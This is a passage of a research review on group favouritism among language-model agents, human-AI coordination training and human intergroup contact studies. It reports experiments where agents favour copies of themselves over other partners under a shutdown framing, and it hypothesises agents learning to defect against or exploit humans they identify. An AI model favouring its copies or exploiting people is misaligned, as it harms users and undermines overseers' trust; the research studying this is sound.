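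The researchers hid the family names, showed the true ones, or shuffled them so that every agent saw a false family for itself and its peers. To measure factions, they recorded how often an agent that had received another's vote voted the same way in the next round. An algorithm sorted the agents into clusters that tended to agree, and the researchers scored how closely these clusters matched the labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

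| Labels shown | Compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Families shown | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

Del Giudice and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did.

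When the researchers shuffled the names, the agents formed factions around their new labels, because each agent could still see who shared its label. The agents also mostly accepted what the prompt said about them. When the researchers asked the models which family they belonged to, the models named the right one in 35 per cent of answers without a label and repeated a false label in 78 per cent of answers when given one.

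The models readily sided with anyone who had a matching label, a tendency that label randomization would have to overcome if used as a training method. The experiment did not test this method, because the models learned nothing from one run to the next and so could not discover that the labels had no fixed meaning.

The family names might have mattered because of the models' reputations. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with five colours and changed which family had which colour from run to run. Factions formed in every experiment. In Exclusion they often matched the colours more closely than they had matched the family names, with a score as high as 0.95.

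Hiding the labels worked even though writing style remained as a possible proxy. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it than other messages, so style contained some information about family, but the agents did not form factions around it. The agents also kept fixed names such as "agent_3" throughout a game, and these caused no split because nothing had linked them to a group.

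Anonymity can also help when no groups are involved. According to Del Giudice and colleagues, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) found in *When identity skews debate* that debating agents gave their own earlier answers a different weight from their peers' answers, and that hiding who had written each answer reduced this bias. The cue was authorship, so the finding supports hiding identity in general but not any particular claim about groups.

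### What the factions cost

Factions made the games harder to win. When twelve agents were split into four families of three, a leader needed nine votes. A family that backed its own candidate supplied only three, so at least two other families had to vote for that candidate too. With twelve agents, true labels lowered the success rate from 99 to 86 per cent in Leader Election and from 82.5 to 50 per cent in Exclusion.

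The overall success rate in the paper is 96 per cent without labels and 81 per cent with true ones. These figures match the average over both games and all group sizes if Exclusion with 25 agents is left out. In that case, only 8 of 100 unlabelled runs succeeded, and no labelled run did. Labelled groups also took about 30 per cent more rounds to decide and generated 55 per cent more tokens, the units of text that language models process.

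Shuffled labels did somewhat less damage than true ones in these two games but more in a third task, where the agents elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question counted as the group's. Groups of nine answered 82 per cent of questions correctly without labels, 75 per cent with true labels and 72 per cent with shuffled ones. Factions formed here too, although each question had a right answer and agents gained nothing by following a peer with the same label.

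These experiments concern coordination. The agents had no resources of their own to share or withhold, so the results do not show whether they would have exploited agents from another family. The researchers also tested only openly available models in text-based games.

### A bias that builds up over 500 turns

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) gave agents more ways to treat each other well or badly. Each simulation had 20 agents, split evenly into two groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticize it, gossip to it about someone else, or respond neutrally. Each agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised trust on both sides by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and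 a neutral response left it unchanged.

Lee tested six small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, and ran each condition 20 times. When agents could not see their partners' groups, average trust in the two groups differed by less than 0.008. When they could, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. This gap was still growing when the simulation ended.

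The agents discriminated by withholding kindness from the other group. In one run, an agent that trusted two partners equally greeted the one from the other group neutrally, then complimented the one from its own. Criticism and gossip did not become more common when labels were visible. A developer who counted only total compliments and criticisms could therefore miss the bias, which appears only when the counts are separated by the recipient's group.

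The prompt displayed the labels up to 21 times per turn, so Lee also tried showing only the agent's own group and its current partner's. All six models were still biased, but the effect was only 34 to 80 per cent of its original size. Showing agents labels less often may therefore help, but it is much less effective than hiding them.

The size of the trust gap depends heavily on the rules of the simulation. Agents saw their current trust scores on every turn, and every compliment raised the scores of both agents, so a small initial preference could keep growing. Agents also gave up nothing by being kind. In another condition, Lee limited agents to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of their own turns, which did not increase the bias in any model. But this limit gave agents no reason to hold back, because they gained nothing by leaving their allowance unused.

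### When giving has a price

Chen directly tested whether agents allocate points differently when giving them to others means keeping fewer for themselves. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups first played ten rounds in which they divided points among one another. Each agent then made one-off decisions, with or without a record of those rounds and with or without visible labels. In one version, the agent split ten points between one member of each group and received nothing itself, as in Tajfel's basic design. In the other, it could also keep points for itself.

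Favouritism here means the points given to the member of the agent's own group minus those given to the other candidate. When giving was free, labels alone produced favouritism of more than 3 points in 12 of the 15 OpenAI models. When agents could keep points, this favouritism fell by about 2 to 7 points in all 12. The record of earlier rounds then mattered more, increasing favouritism in 13 of the 15 models, by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them.

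The table gives results for some of the OpenAI models and three Anthropic models. The last two columns come from tests in which Chen wrote the history and hid the labels but left the agents' names visible.

| Model | Label alone, free giving | Label alone, costly giving | Added by real history, costly giving | Scripted history: each group favours itself | Scripted history: own group favours the other |
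|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

The label effect fell partly because agents had fewer points to divide. In one test with no history, they kept about four of their ten points, which left six. If they had kept dividing in the same proportions, a gap of 6.2 points would have fallen to about 3.7. For GPT-4.1 mini it fell to 1.84, so the smaller budget is probably not the whole explanation. The history effect is partly due to the opposite change, because agents with a history kept fewer points on most models and so had more to distribute unequally.

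The cost also existed only in the prompt, since a model has no use for points. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that researchers do not know what models want, and that such experiments may rely on a model's willingness to play along. Chen's results show that the models respond to a stated cost, but not how they would behave if cooperation interfered with a goal they had learned to pursue.

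### What the agents had seen

As already described, agents that Chen gave a scripted history tended to copy what their own group had done in it.

An agent that looks fair when tested only with copies of itself may still favour its own group, as GPT-6 Astra did. In live games, Astra split points five and five in 590 of 592 replies, so every group of Astra agents produced an even-handed history and continued to follow it. But when Chen gave Astra a history in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. The bias was 4.96 points when Astra saw only what others had done, and 0.23 when it saw only its own past choices.

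Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, followed its group when the group was generous to outsiders, but showed little favouritism when each group had favoured its own members. This is close to what the training changes are meant to produce. Chen did not train the model and can't say which part of its training was responsible, but the result shows that a language model can copy generosity more readily than favouritism.

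In another script, each group still favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group. When Chen displayed the labels in this test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to favouring their own group, by 0.5 and 1.4 points respectively. Visible labels can therefore make an agent give less weight to a candidate's past conduct, even when the record is clear.

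When a member of an agent's own group won a tournament and shared the prize, the agent hardly changed how it treated uninvolved members, except on the two smallest models that Chen tested. The agents seem to have inferred a norm only from repeated behaviour, not from a single generous act.

These estimates come from only four to eight groups for each combination of model and condition, although each group supplied many decisions. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to about zero. On the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried, so the claim about history is better supported for them.

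### Whether a bare label is enough

The two papers seem to disagree. Del Giudice and colleagues argue that the label itself causes factions, while Chen argues that a label does little by itself once a decision means giving something up. Several differences between their tasks could explain the disagreement.

The most obvious difference is whether agents had to give something up to favour their own group. An agent in Leader Election gave up nothing by voting with its own family. The game therefore resembles the version of Chen's task that required no sacrifice, in which labels alone had a large effect on most models. Lee's simulation also required no sacrifice and also found an effect. The three studies are consistent on this point, and the apparent conflict comes from comparing the version of Chen's task that required a sacrifice with the other two studies.

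Interactions in earlier rounds may also have contributed to the factions. The agents in Leader Election exchanged votes and messages for several rounds, and the researchers measured agreement over the whole game. A slight preference for a matching label in the first round could have given the agents a pattern to follow in the second. Del Giudice and colleagues show that the process does not start without labels, but not how much of the final split comes from the labels and how much from what the agents then saw each other do. Comparing the first votes, which agents cast before receiving any messages, with later ones would help to separate the two.

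Labels also had a use in the voting games that they did not have in Chen's task. The agents had to settle on one of many equally good candidates, and voting for a member of their own group was a simple way to choose. Agents dividing points can always split them evenly. Labels might therefore matter more in practice when agents have to choose a partner or a leader than when they can treat everyone alike.

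Finally, the studies used different models. Neither Lee nor Del Giudice and colleagues tested the most capable commercial models, and in Chen's experiments GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 ignored a bare label even when giving was free. But the difference in models can't be the main explanation, because labels strongly affected many other commercial models in the free version. The most informative next experiment would give the same models both tasks and charge agents in the voting game for supporting a candidate.

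### Strangers and changes of group

How agents treat partners they have never met matters most for cross-group generalization. Chen introduced two strangers, one from each group, who had no record. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents that had a history with their own groups extended their favouritism to these strangers, applying what they had learned about particular individuals to others with the same label. On GPT-4.1 mini, the history added 3.49 points, nearly as much as it did with familiar partners.

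Chen then wrote a continuation in which the agent moved to another group. When it next divided points between two strangers, it gave more to the one from its new group than to the one from its old group on 14 of the 15 models. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the gap was 9.8 points. The agents favoured whoever shared their current label, rather than keeping a preference for a particular name such as Blue or Gold.

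This agrees with the result of shuffling labels in the voting games. It also fits the weakness described earlier, that under label randomization an agent can still favour a matching label if teammates always share one.

The agents differed more in how they treated old acquaintances. After the change of label, five models, including GPT-6 Astra, continued to reward former groupmates who had been good to them but treated strangers from their old group as outsiders. Others, including GPT-5.6 Terra, shifted their support entirely to the new group.

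Chen's test with new names, described earlier, showed that agents relied on familiar names when they could not see labels. When labels were visible, new names made no difference for 11 models and shifted results for the rest by at most 1.4 points. The agents therefore needed either a label or a familiar name to identify group members. Once agents have learned who belongs to which group, hiding the labels will not help much unless the names change too. Hiding labels from the beginning worked in the voting games and in Lee's simulation, even though the agents kept their names.

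Chen uses this finding to criticise Lee, as if Lee had found favouritism that persisted when labels were hidden and had taken it for a lasting bias. That criticism seems misplaced, because Lee's agents showed no bias when labels were hidden, and the discrimination Lee calls invisible to audits was invisible only in overall counts of agents' actions.

### Partners described as copies

Agents may also respond to how closely a partner resembles them. Perrault and Wilder changed only the description of the partner, which was always another model, as Wang and colleagues did with the partners they described as human. They told an agent that it had to earn credits to pay its own running costs and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The agent then chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and its partner.

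GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as much as its own when the prompt described the partner as its "continuation", as a "fork" of itself or as having similar goals. It valued other partners' credits less. The continuation and fork descriptions differed only in that one word, and both partners had a copy of everything Sol had seen. But Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could receive 10,000 credits, and almost never did so for a fork.

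That looks like a strong effect of a bare label, even where the stated downside was very large. But unlike arbitrary names such as Kappa and Tilon, "continuation" and "fork" have meanings that a model can pick up from human writing, and "continuation" suggests that the partner is the agent's own future. Similarity can also be more than a marker, because two agents with the same weights are likely to behave alike.

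Perrault and Wilder distinguish two reasons for helping a partner. An agent may value the partner's success for its own sake, or it may expect helping to serve the agent's own goals, for instance by earning it a good reputation. They tested for the second reason by telling agents that future partners would see their choices. Sol and another model, GLM 5.3, then gave more to others, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed its choices little. Fable already treated nearly every partner generously, although it was more willing to let a partner shut down if the prompt said that partner spent spare credits on video games.

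If an agent favours its copies because they share its goals, its behaviour should change when their interests conflict. If it cares about the copies themselves, it may continue to help them at its own expense, and removing the reward for doing so during training might have little effect. Perrault and Wilder used only prompts, and they warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour. Their results therefore support the method more strongly than they support conclusions about any model's lasting dispositions.

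### Fine-tuning on partisan text

One study did change the models themselves, though it measured what they wrote instead of how they cooperated. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 language models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about others. Only some of the models with further training did. This suggests that later training can reduce the bias, but comparing the models can't show which part of that training helps.

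The preprint *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) models on Twitter posts by American partisans. The models' favouritism towards their own group increased, and their hostility to the other group increased more. After fine-tuning, the sentences they wrote about the other group were almost seven times more likely to be negative than those about their own.

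Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues then removed from the training data half of the sentences that were positive about the writer's own group, or half of those that were negative about the other group. Either change reduced the biases only slightly, which suggests that developers who try to prevent group bias by filtering text may have to filter thoroughly. The result does not mean that removing all such sentences would fail, because half of a large set still contains many hostile examples.

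A model could write hostile sentences about a group and still cooperate with its members, or write fairly about the group while giving them fewer points. To test the training changes on language-model agents, developers could fine-tune a model on games in which sharing a label with a partner predicts neither the partner's conduct nor the agent's reward. They could then test it with unfamiliar labels, a real choice about who gets what, and a history in which its own group has favoured its own members. GPT-6 Astra would have passed a version of this test without that history, even before any such training.

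## Training with human partners and models of human play

The experiments with labelled language-model agents involved no human partners, even when a prompt described a partner as human. Researchers who train agents to play cooperative games have more often tested them with real people, and they can prepare an agent for this in three ways.

The most direct way to train an agent to cooperate with people is to have it play with them throughout training, but reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can supply. In one experiment described below, each agent trained for a billion steps, while the people who later tested the agents played 300 steps a minute. At that speed, one person would have to play without a break for more than six years to train a single agent.

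Developers can instead record people playing, train a model to imitate them, and let the agent practise with the model. Or they can use no human data and train the agent with artificial partners varied enough that some may happen to play like a person.

These methods differ from just testing a finished agent with people, as researchers did in Capture the Flag and with the Other-Play agents in Hanabi. In the studies below, too, people played with the agents only after training.

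### Partners imitated from human data

By 2019, agents trained with other agents had beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that this success would not carry over to cooperative games. An agent benefits when its opponent makes a mistake but loses out when its teammate does, especially if it was relying on the teammate to play well. In their example, an agent makes a choice that would earn 8 points if its partner also chose well, but earns only 1 because the partner doesn't.

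They tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, where serving a soup made from three onions earns both cooks 20 points. The five kitchens cause different problems. In one, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in another, a counter separates them so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They used behaviour cloning on the first set, training a model to predict a person's next action, and then trained an agent to cook with this model. They used the second set to train another model, the human proxy, which stood in for a person in simulated tests.

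Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents. One had trained with the human model, one had trained in self-play, and one came from a population of agents that trained together, with copies of the best replacing the worst. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more with people than either of the others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the stronger alternative in the other two, where the human model imitated people poorly.

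The advantage was smaller with people than with the human proxy, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, those agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The study measured points but did not report which agent people preferred.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model helped only because it was more erratic than a self-play partner and so prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. If it were true, developers might not need human data.

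### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the necessary variety from artificial partners alone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, is a form of mixed-population training. Developers train 32 agents separately in self-play, starting from different random settings, and save each one at the beginning of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. A new agent then trains with these 96 versions as partners.

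Because the 32 agents learn separately, they can settle on different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around the kitchen. Their earlier versions play badly, as a human beginner might. Including these unskilled partners in the pool greatly improved the new agent's results. With a human proxy, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

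The researchers recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents and earned 10 cents for every soup. They delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained in self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. Removing the unskilled partners from the Fictitious Co-Play agent's training pool made it significantly worse with people too.

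After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. On average they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative. The evidence was weakest for the comparison with the agent trained on human data (*p* = 0.047), and that result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons. Participants also preferred the agent trained on human data to the one from the population that learned together, although the two delivered similar numbers of soups, so they evidently cared about more than the score. One participant noticed that some partners moved out of the way while others got stuck until the participant moved.

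Human data may still be useful despite this result. Strouse and colleagues trained their human model on about a third as much play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues used, so more data might have narrowed the gap. They also suggest combining the two approaches by adding human-like partners to a varied pool.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, tried to make the pool of training partners more varied by giving the partners extra reward for unpredictable actions and for differing from one another. They then paired the new agent more often with the partners it worked with least well. With real people, the agent scored higher on average than Fictitious Co-Play and about as well as two people playing together. But in the simulated comparison, they gave Fictitious Co-Play only ten self-play agents instead of 32.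 This may have put it at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues had found that scores kept rising up to about 32 agents.

### Recent methods

Newer work has looked for better ways to generate partners. In *Learning to cooperate with humans using generative agents* (2024), Liang and colleagues drew them from a generative model of human play, which can produce many different human-like partners. In *POPGEN* (2026), Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues instead used a language model, which first writes descriptions of different ways to play, such as a cook who concentrates on bringing onions to the pot. It then writes a program for each description and revises it based on how it plays. On average, the finished programs behaved as described in about two thirds of trial runs.

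Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with these partners in four games with shared rewards, including Overcooked. Their agents had the highest average score in all four, but in Overcooked and one other game, the margin over the best older method was within the variation between training runs. The clearest improvement was in how the agents divided the work. In Overcooked, they took on every part of the job and adjusted to what their partner was doing, while most of the older methods produced agents that almost never carried onions.

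The held-out partners in these tests were all programs written in advance, not people, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that a study with humans "remains necessary". In their version of Fictitious Co-Play, nearly all the training partners specialized in fetching onions, so the agent never learned to fetch them itself and scored zero with at least one test partner. Yet Strouse and colleagues' version had done better with people than any method it was compared with. A method's ranking with artificial partners may therefore be a poor predictor of its ranking with people.

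Other recent studies also use stand-ins for human partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) reports that changing how the system selects training tasks improved results with a human proxy in five test layouts. Researchers still run experiments with people, as in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026).

### Competence at a shared task

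The Overcooked studies are good evidence that agents can learn to work with people they have never met. They are much weaker evidence about whether cooperation generalizes across groups, because both cooks receive the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by treating a person badly.

These kitchens also have only two cooks, so the agent never has to decide whom to help. It could learn to predict people well and still abandon them as soon as another partner offered more reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partners' preferences or welfare.

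A more relevant test would need at least three players. Suppose an agent can either keep 1 point or give it up so that a person or another AI, whichever the agent chooses, gets 3 points. Researchers could record how often it helps each one when both have behaved the same way. None of the studies above includes such a choice, and their scores don't predict how an agent would make it.

An agent trained with both people and programs might also learn to tell them apart without a label. Strouse and colleagues found that people in Overcooked stood still for much of the game, which agents trained in self-play had not encountered in their partners. An agent could therefore learn to treat standing still as a sign that its partner is human. In Overcooked, recognizing a person would probably help both players, because the agent could adapt to a slower partner. But in a social dilemma, the agent could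 use the same information to decide whom to exploit.

### When an agent believes its partner is human

Wang and colleagues come closer to testing whom an agent favours, although their agents gave up nothing and no people took part. Each of their 64 language-model agents, all built on GPT-4o mini, played a school student in one of two groups. An agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 treated both students about equally, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the first student and less to the second. In one version, for example, column 7 gave 12 points to each, while column 4 gave 15 to the first and 9 to the second.

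When the two students came from different groups, the researchers always listed the one from the agent's own group first, so a low column number meant favouritism. As a baseline, agents also divided points between two students from the same group. The researchers used three tables, which differed in how much the second student lost when the first one gained. They then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human and repeated the experiment. The results below are average column numbers.

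| Approximate loss to the other student per point gained | Other group are agents | Baselines | Other group described as human | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.78 and 6.72 | 6.73 | 6.70 and 6.86 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.84 and 6.88 | 6.72 | 6.91 and 6.91 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 and 6.47 | 6.95 | 7.05 and 6.94 |

Agents' choices moved two to four columns towards their own group when the other group was also made up of agents. When the prompt described the other group as human, the choices moved less than a fifth of a column, which was not statistically significant.

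The bias was largest in the table where favouring one student took the fewest points from the other. An uneven split also raised the total number of points in that table, so agents may have been trying to avoid waste. But when both students came from the same group, agents mostly chose the middle column, even though an uneven split would still have raised the total. Group membership therefore mattered, though favouritism may have been easier because the other student lost less.

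Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned from human writing a general tendency to favour its own group. They think it also learned a separate norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when it believes a human is present. Favouritism returned after the researchers planted doubts about whether the other group was human, which supports this explanation. They conclude that an agent may be biased against people whenever it is unsure that they are human. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because they never tested agents that were unsure without having been misled.

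The agents also played students in Group A or Group B, not machines facing people, and they favoured their own group, so the study is weak evidence that language models side with AI against humans. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model. In Chen's experiments, GPT-6 Astra and two recent Claude models ignored arbitrary labels when giving was free, so they might show no bias that the word "human" could remove.

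### What a belief about humans means for training

The result still points to a problem for training with people. An agent may treat human partners well because it has learned to cooperate with anyone who behaves well, or because it has learned to cooperate with partners it believes are human. Either agent would behave well in tests where people are clearly identified as human. In the second case, though, the belief works as a group marker, and the agent will not treat people well when it mistakes them for machines. For example, an agent that cooperates only with partners it believes are human, and recognizes nine people in ten, will treat the tenth as it treats machines.

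In practice, an agent is likely to mistake some people for programs and some programs for people. A person may write through a translation program or send requests through an automated system, and a program can imitate a person. Developers could test whether the agent relies on these labels by pairing it with both people and programs, and describing each kind of partner correctly in some trials and incorrectly in others. If the agent's behaviour follows the description even when partners act alike, its cooperation depends on the marker.

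Some differences in how an agent treats humans and machines are acceptable, however. A developer may want an agent to care more about a person's losses than a program's, because the person can be harmed. The agent should keep that distinction but still behave acceptably when it is unsure which kind of partner it has. Hiding the partner's description in some training episodes would let it practice acting under that uncertainty. As with identity dropout generally, it might still learn separate habits for when the description is visible.

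### How people treat artificial partners

How people treat agents matters, as well as how agents treat people. If people cooperate with machines less than other machines do, a partner being human becomes a predictor of defection.

In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) preregistered the hypothesis that people would discriminate more against AI than against humans. In their experiment, 500 people in the United States judged whether a briefly displayed group of dots contained more or fewer than a given number. They then allocated resources, knowing whether another participant had made the same judgement. About half were told that this other participant was a person and the rest that it was an AI, but in both cases the participant was fictitious.

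People favoured a partner who agreed with them, and did so about equally whether the partner was human or artificial. Three scales measured this from −12 to 12, where 0 means that agreement made no difference and positive scores mean favouring a partner who agreed. In the AI condition, the average scores were 3.46, 1.26 and 3.04. The estimated difference between the human and AI conditions was 0.047, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.606. People's trust in AI and familiarity with it were not related to their choices.

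This counts against the idea that people automatically discriminate more against machines. However, the scores measure how much agreement mattered, and each participant dealt with only one kind of partner, so the experiment might miss someone who generally gave less to machines, whether or not the machines agreed with them. Participants also kept nothing for themselves, so the study cannot show whether they would exploit an AI for their own gain. In addition, 32 participants doubted that the other participant existed or found it odd to allocate money to an AI, although excluding them did not significantly change the results.

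Zhuang and colleagues also discuss other research, with mixed results. In a game where players entrusted coins to each other, people at first cooperated with robots about as much as with humans, then came to trust the robots more. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with a computer than with human players, but the difference shrank when they learned that it was a computer. This suggests that people's behaviour, like an agent's, can depend on what they know about their partner.

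### What an agent could learn from people

Whether a small difference in people's behaviour affects the agent depends on the game. With the payoffs used earlier for the boat race, an agent with an assigned partner does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than a third of the time. Suppose people cooperate 50 per cent of the time when they think their partner is a person and 30 per cent when they know their partner is a machine. Cooperating earns the agent 1.5 points on average in the first case and 0.9 in the second, while defecting earns 1 in both. The agent would therefore learn to cooperate with people who don't know it is a machine and defect against those who do. If artificial partners in the same training pool cooperated 60 per cent of the time, the agent would also learn to treat machines better than people.

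The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a weakness in models of human play. Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues recorded people playing with other people. Using such recordings does little harm in Overcooked, because all the players share the goal of delivering soup. In a social dilemma, a model built from them would imitate how people treat one another, and an agent trained with it might rely on more cooperation than people would give a machine. Training with varied artificial partners wouldn't solve this, since nothing makes those partners respond to an AI as people do.

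Carroll and colleagues, for a different reason, suggest a partial remedy, which is to periodically record new games between people and the current agent and use them to update the human model. In a social dilemma, these recordings would also show how people treat the agent, if the players know as much about the agent as people will when they use it. But if people have begun to defect because the agent defects against them, the agent will learn from the new data to keep defecting. The developer would then have to include people who return cooperation, or reward the agent for its partners' gains as well as its own.

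## Field experiments on contact between human groups

People favour their own group too, and psychologists have long suggested intergroup contact, or interaction between members of different groups, as a remedy. In several field experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to mixed or single-group teams, as a developer could do with artificial agents. Some of the researchers then checked how participants treated teammates, opponents and strangers from the other group.

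### The contact hypothesis

The American psychologist Gordon Allport set out the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He argued that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice under four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and authorities support the contact. A mixed football team backed by local leaders comes close to meeting all four conditions, while neighbours who only pass each other in the street may meet none.

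Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) pooled more than 500 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, give the average correlation between contact and prejudice across these studies as −0.21. If half the people in a study had contact with the other group, the two halves would differ in prejudice by about 0.43 standard deviations, and the average person with contact would be less prejudiced than about two thirds of those without it.

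Most of these studies compared people who already differed in how much contact they had, and prejudiced people may avoid the other group. Suppose a town has 100 tolerant and 100 prejudiced residents, and contact changes nobody's mind. If 80 of the tolerant residents and 20 of the prejudiced ones have friends in the other group, then 80 per cent of residents with such friends are tolerant, compared with 20 per cent of those without. A survey would find a strong relationship between contact and tolerance, even though contact did not cause it. Scacco and Warren add that participants who know what a study is about may not report their prejudice accurately.

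However, the experiments in the same meta-analysis had a stronger average correlation, −0.34. If self-selection were the main distortion, we would expect a weaker one. Experiments may also overstate the benefits of contact, because experimenters can arrange unusually pleasant contact and measure attitudes as soon as it ends.

In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) applied a stricter standard, including only studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the outcome at least a day later. They found just 27. Contact still reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations on average, but the effect was substantially weaker for ethnic and racial prejudice than for prejudice against groups such as the elderly or the disabled. None of the studies dealt with ethnic or racial prejudice among adults over 25, and hardly any tested whether Allport's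 conditions mattered.

Later reviews have not settled the question. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 experiments on many kinds of remedies for prejudice and found smaller effects in larger studies, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Van Assche, Swart and colleagues (2023), in *Intergroup Contact Is Reliably Associated With Reduced Prejudice*, found that people with more contact are less prejudiced, even when they feel threatened by the other group. Their data are correlational, however, so the reason may be that less prejudiced people seek out more contact.

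### Teammates and opponents

Averaging over many kinds of contact can hide differences in their effects. Sport makes it possible to separate two kinds, because players cooperate with teammates and compete against opponents. In *Types of Contact* (2021), the economist Matt Lowe recruited 1,261 young Indian men from different castes, the hereditary groups into which Hindu society is traditionally divided, and randomly assigned them to play in month-long cricket leagues or to a control group that did not play. He also randomly assigned the players to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and randomly chose their opponents.

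Choosing the opponents at random matters because mixing teams normally changes both a player's teammates and his opponents. Take a league of 20 men, ten from each of two castes, in four teams of five that all play one another. With single-caste teams, a player has no teammates and ten opponents from the other caste. If the organizer draws the teams at random, the player has on average 2.1 teammates and 7.9 opponents from the other caste. Since all ten men from that caste are either teammates or opponents, each additional teammate means one fewer opponent. If the player becomes friendlier to the other caste, it may be because he cooperated with some of its members or because he competed against fewer of them. In Lowe's leagues, men with equally mixed teams could face different numbers of opponents from other castes, so he could estimate the two effects separately.

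VoxDev's *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* reports that contact as teammates increased friendships between castes and made trade more efficient, while contact as opponents reduced both. These outcomes measure behaviour, and several had real stakes. The men voted on who should receive cricket rewards, chose teammates for a future match, and took part in a trading exercise for money. Lowe's 2019 working paper on the same experiment reports that having teammates from other castes reduced favouritism towards one's own caste in the voting by 33 per cent, which left about two thirds of it in place after a month of playing together.

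The men with more mixed teams also picked better players for the future match, as would be expected if they had been passing over good players from other castes. The agents in the boat race similarly passed over willing rowers of the wrong colour. Reducing favouritism can therefore benefit the people who practised it, at least when it had led them to choose worse partners.

The harm from competing is less certain than the benefit from cooperating. The working paper describes the effects of contact with opponents as absent or even harmful, depending on the outcome measured, while the published article concludes that such contact generally reduces interaction between castes. Taking part in a league still led men to treat their own and other castes more equally than men in the control group did, so the good effects outweighed the bad ones even though the leagues were competitive.

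The result supports mixing teams, because mixing gives people teammates from the other group and makes them less likely to meet that group only as opponents. But Lowe compared teams of different compositions and did not redraw them before every match, so the experiment does not show whether a man benefits more from changing teammates often or from keeping the same mixed team for a month.

Trading is the clearest sign that the effect extended beyond cricket. The votes and the choices of teammates were still about cricket, and friendships could form only between men who had met. None of these outcomes shows how the players would have treated men from other castes in a place where nobody had heard of the league.

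### From teammates to strangers

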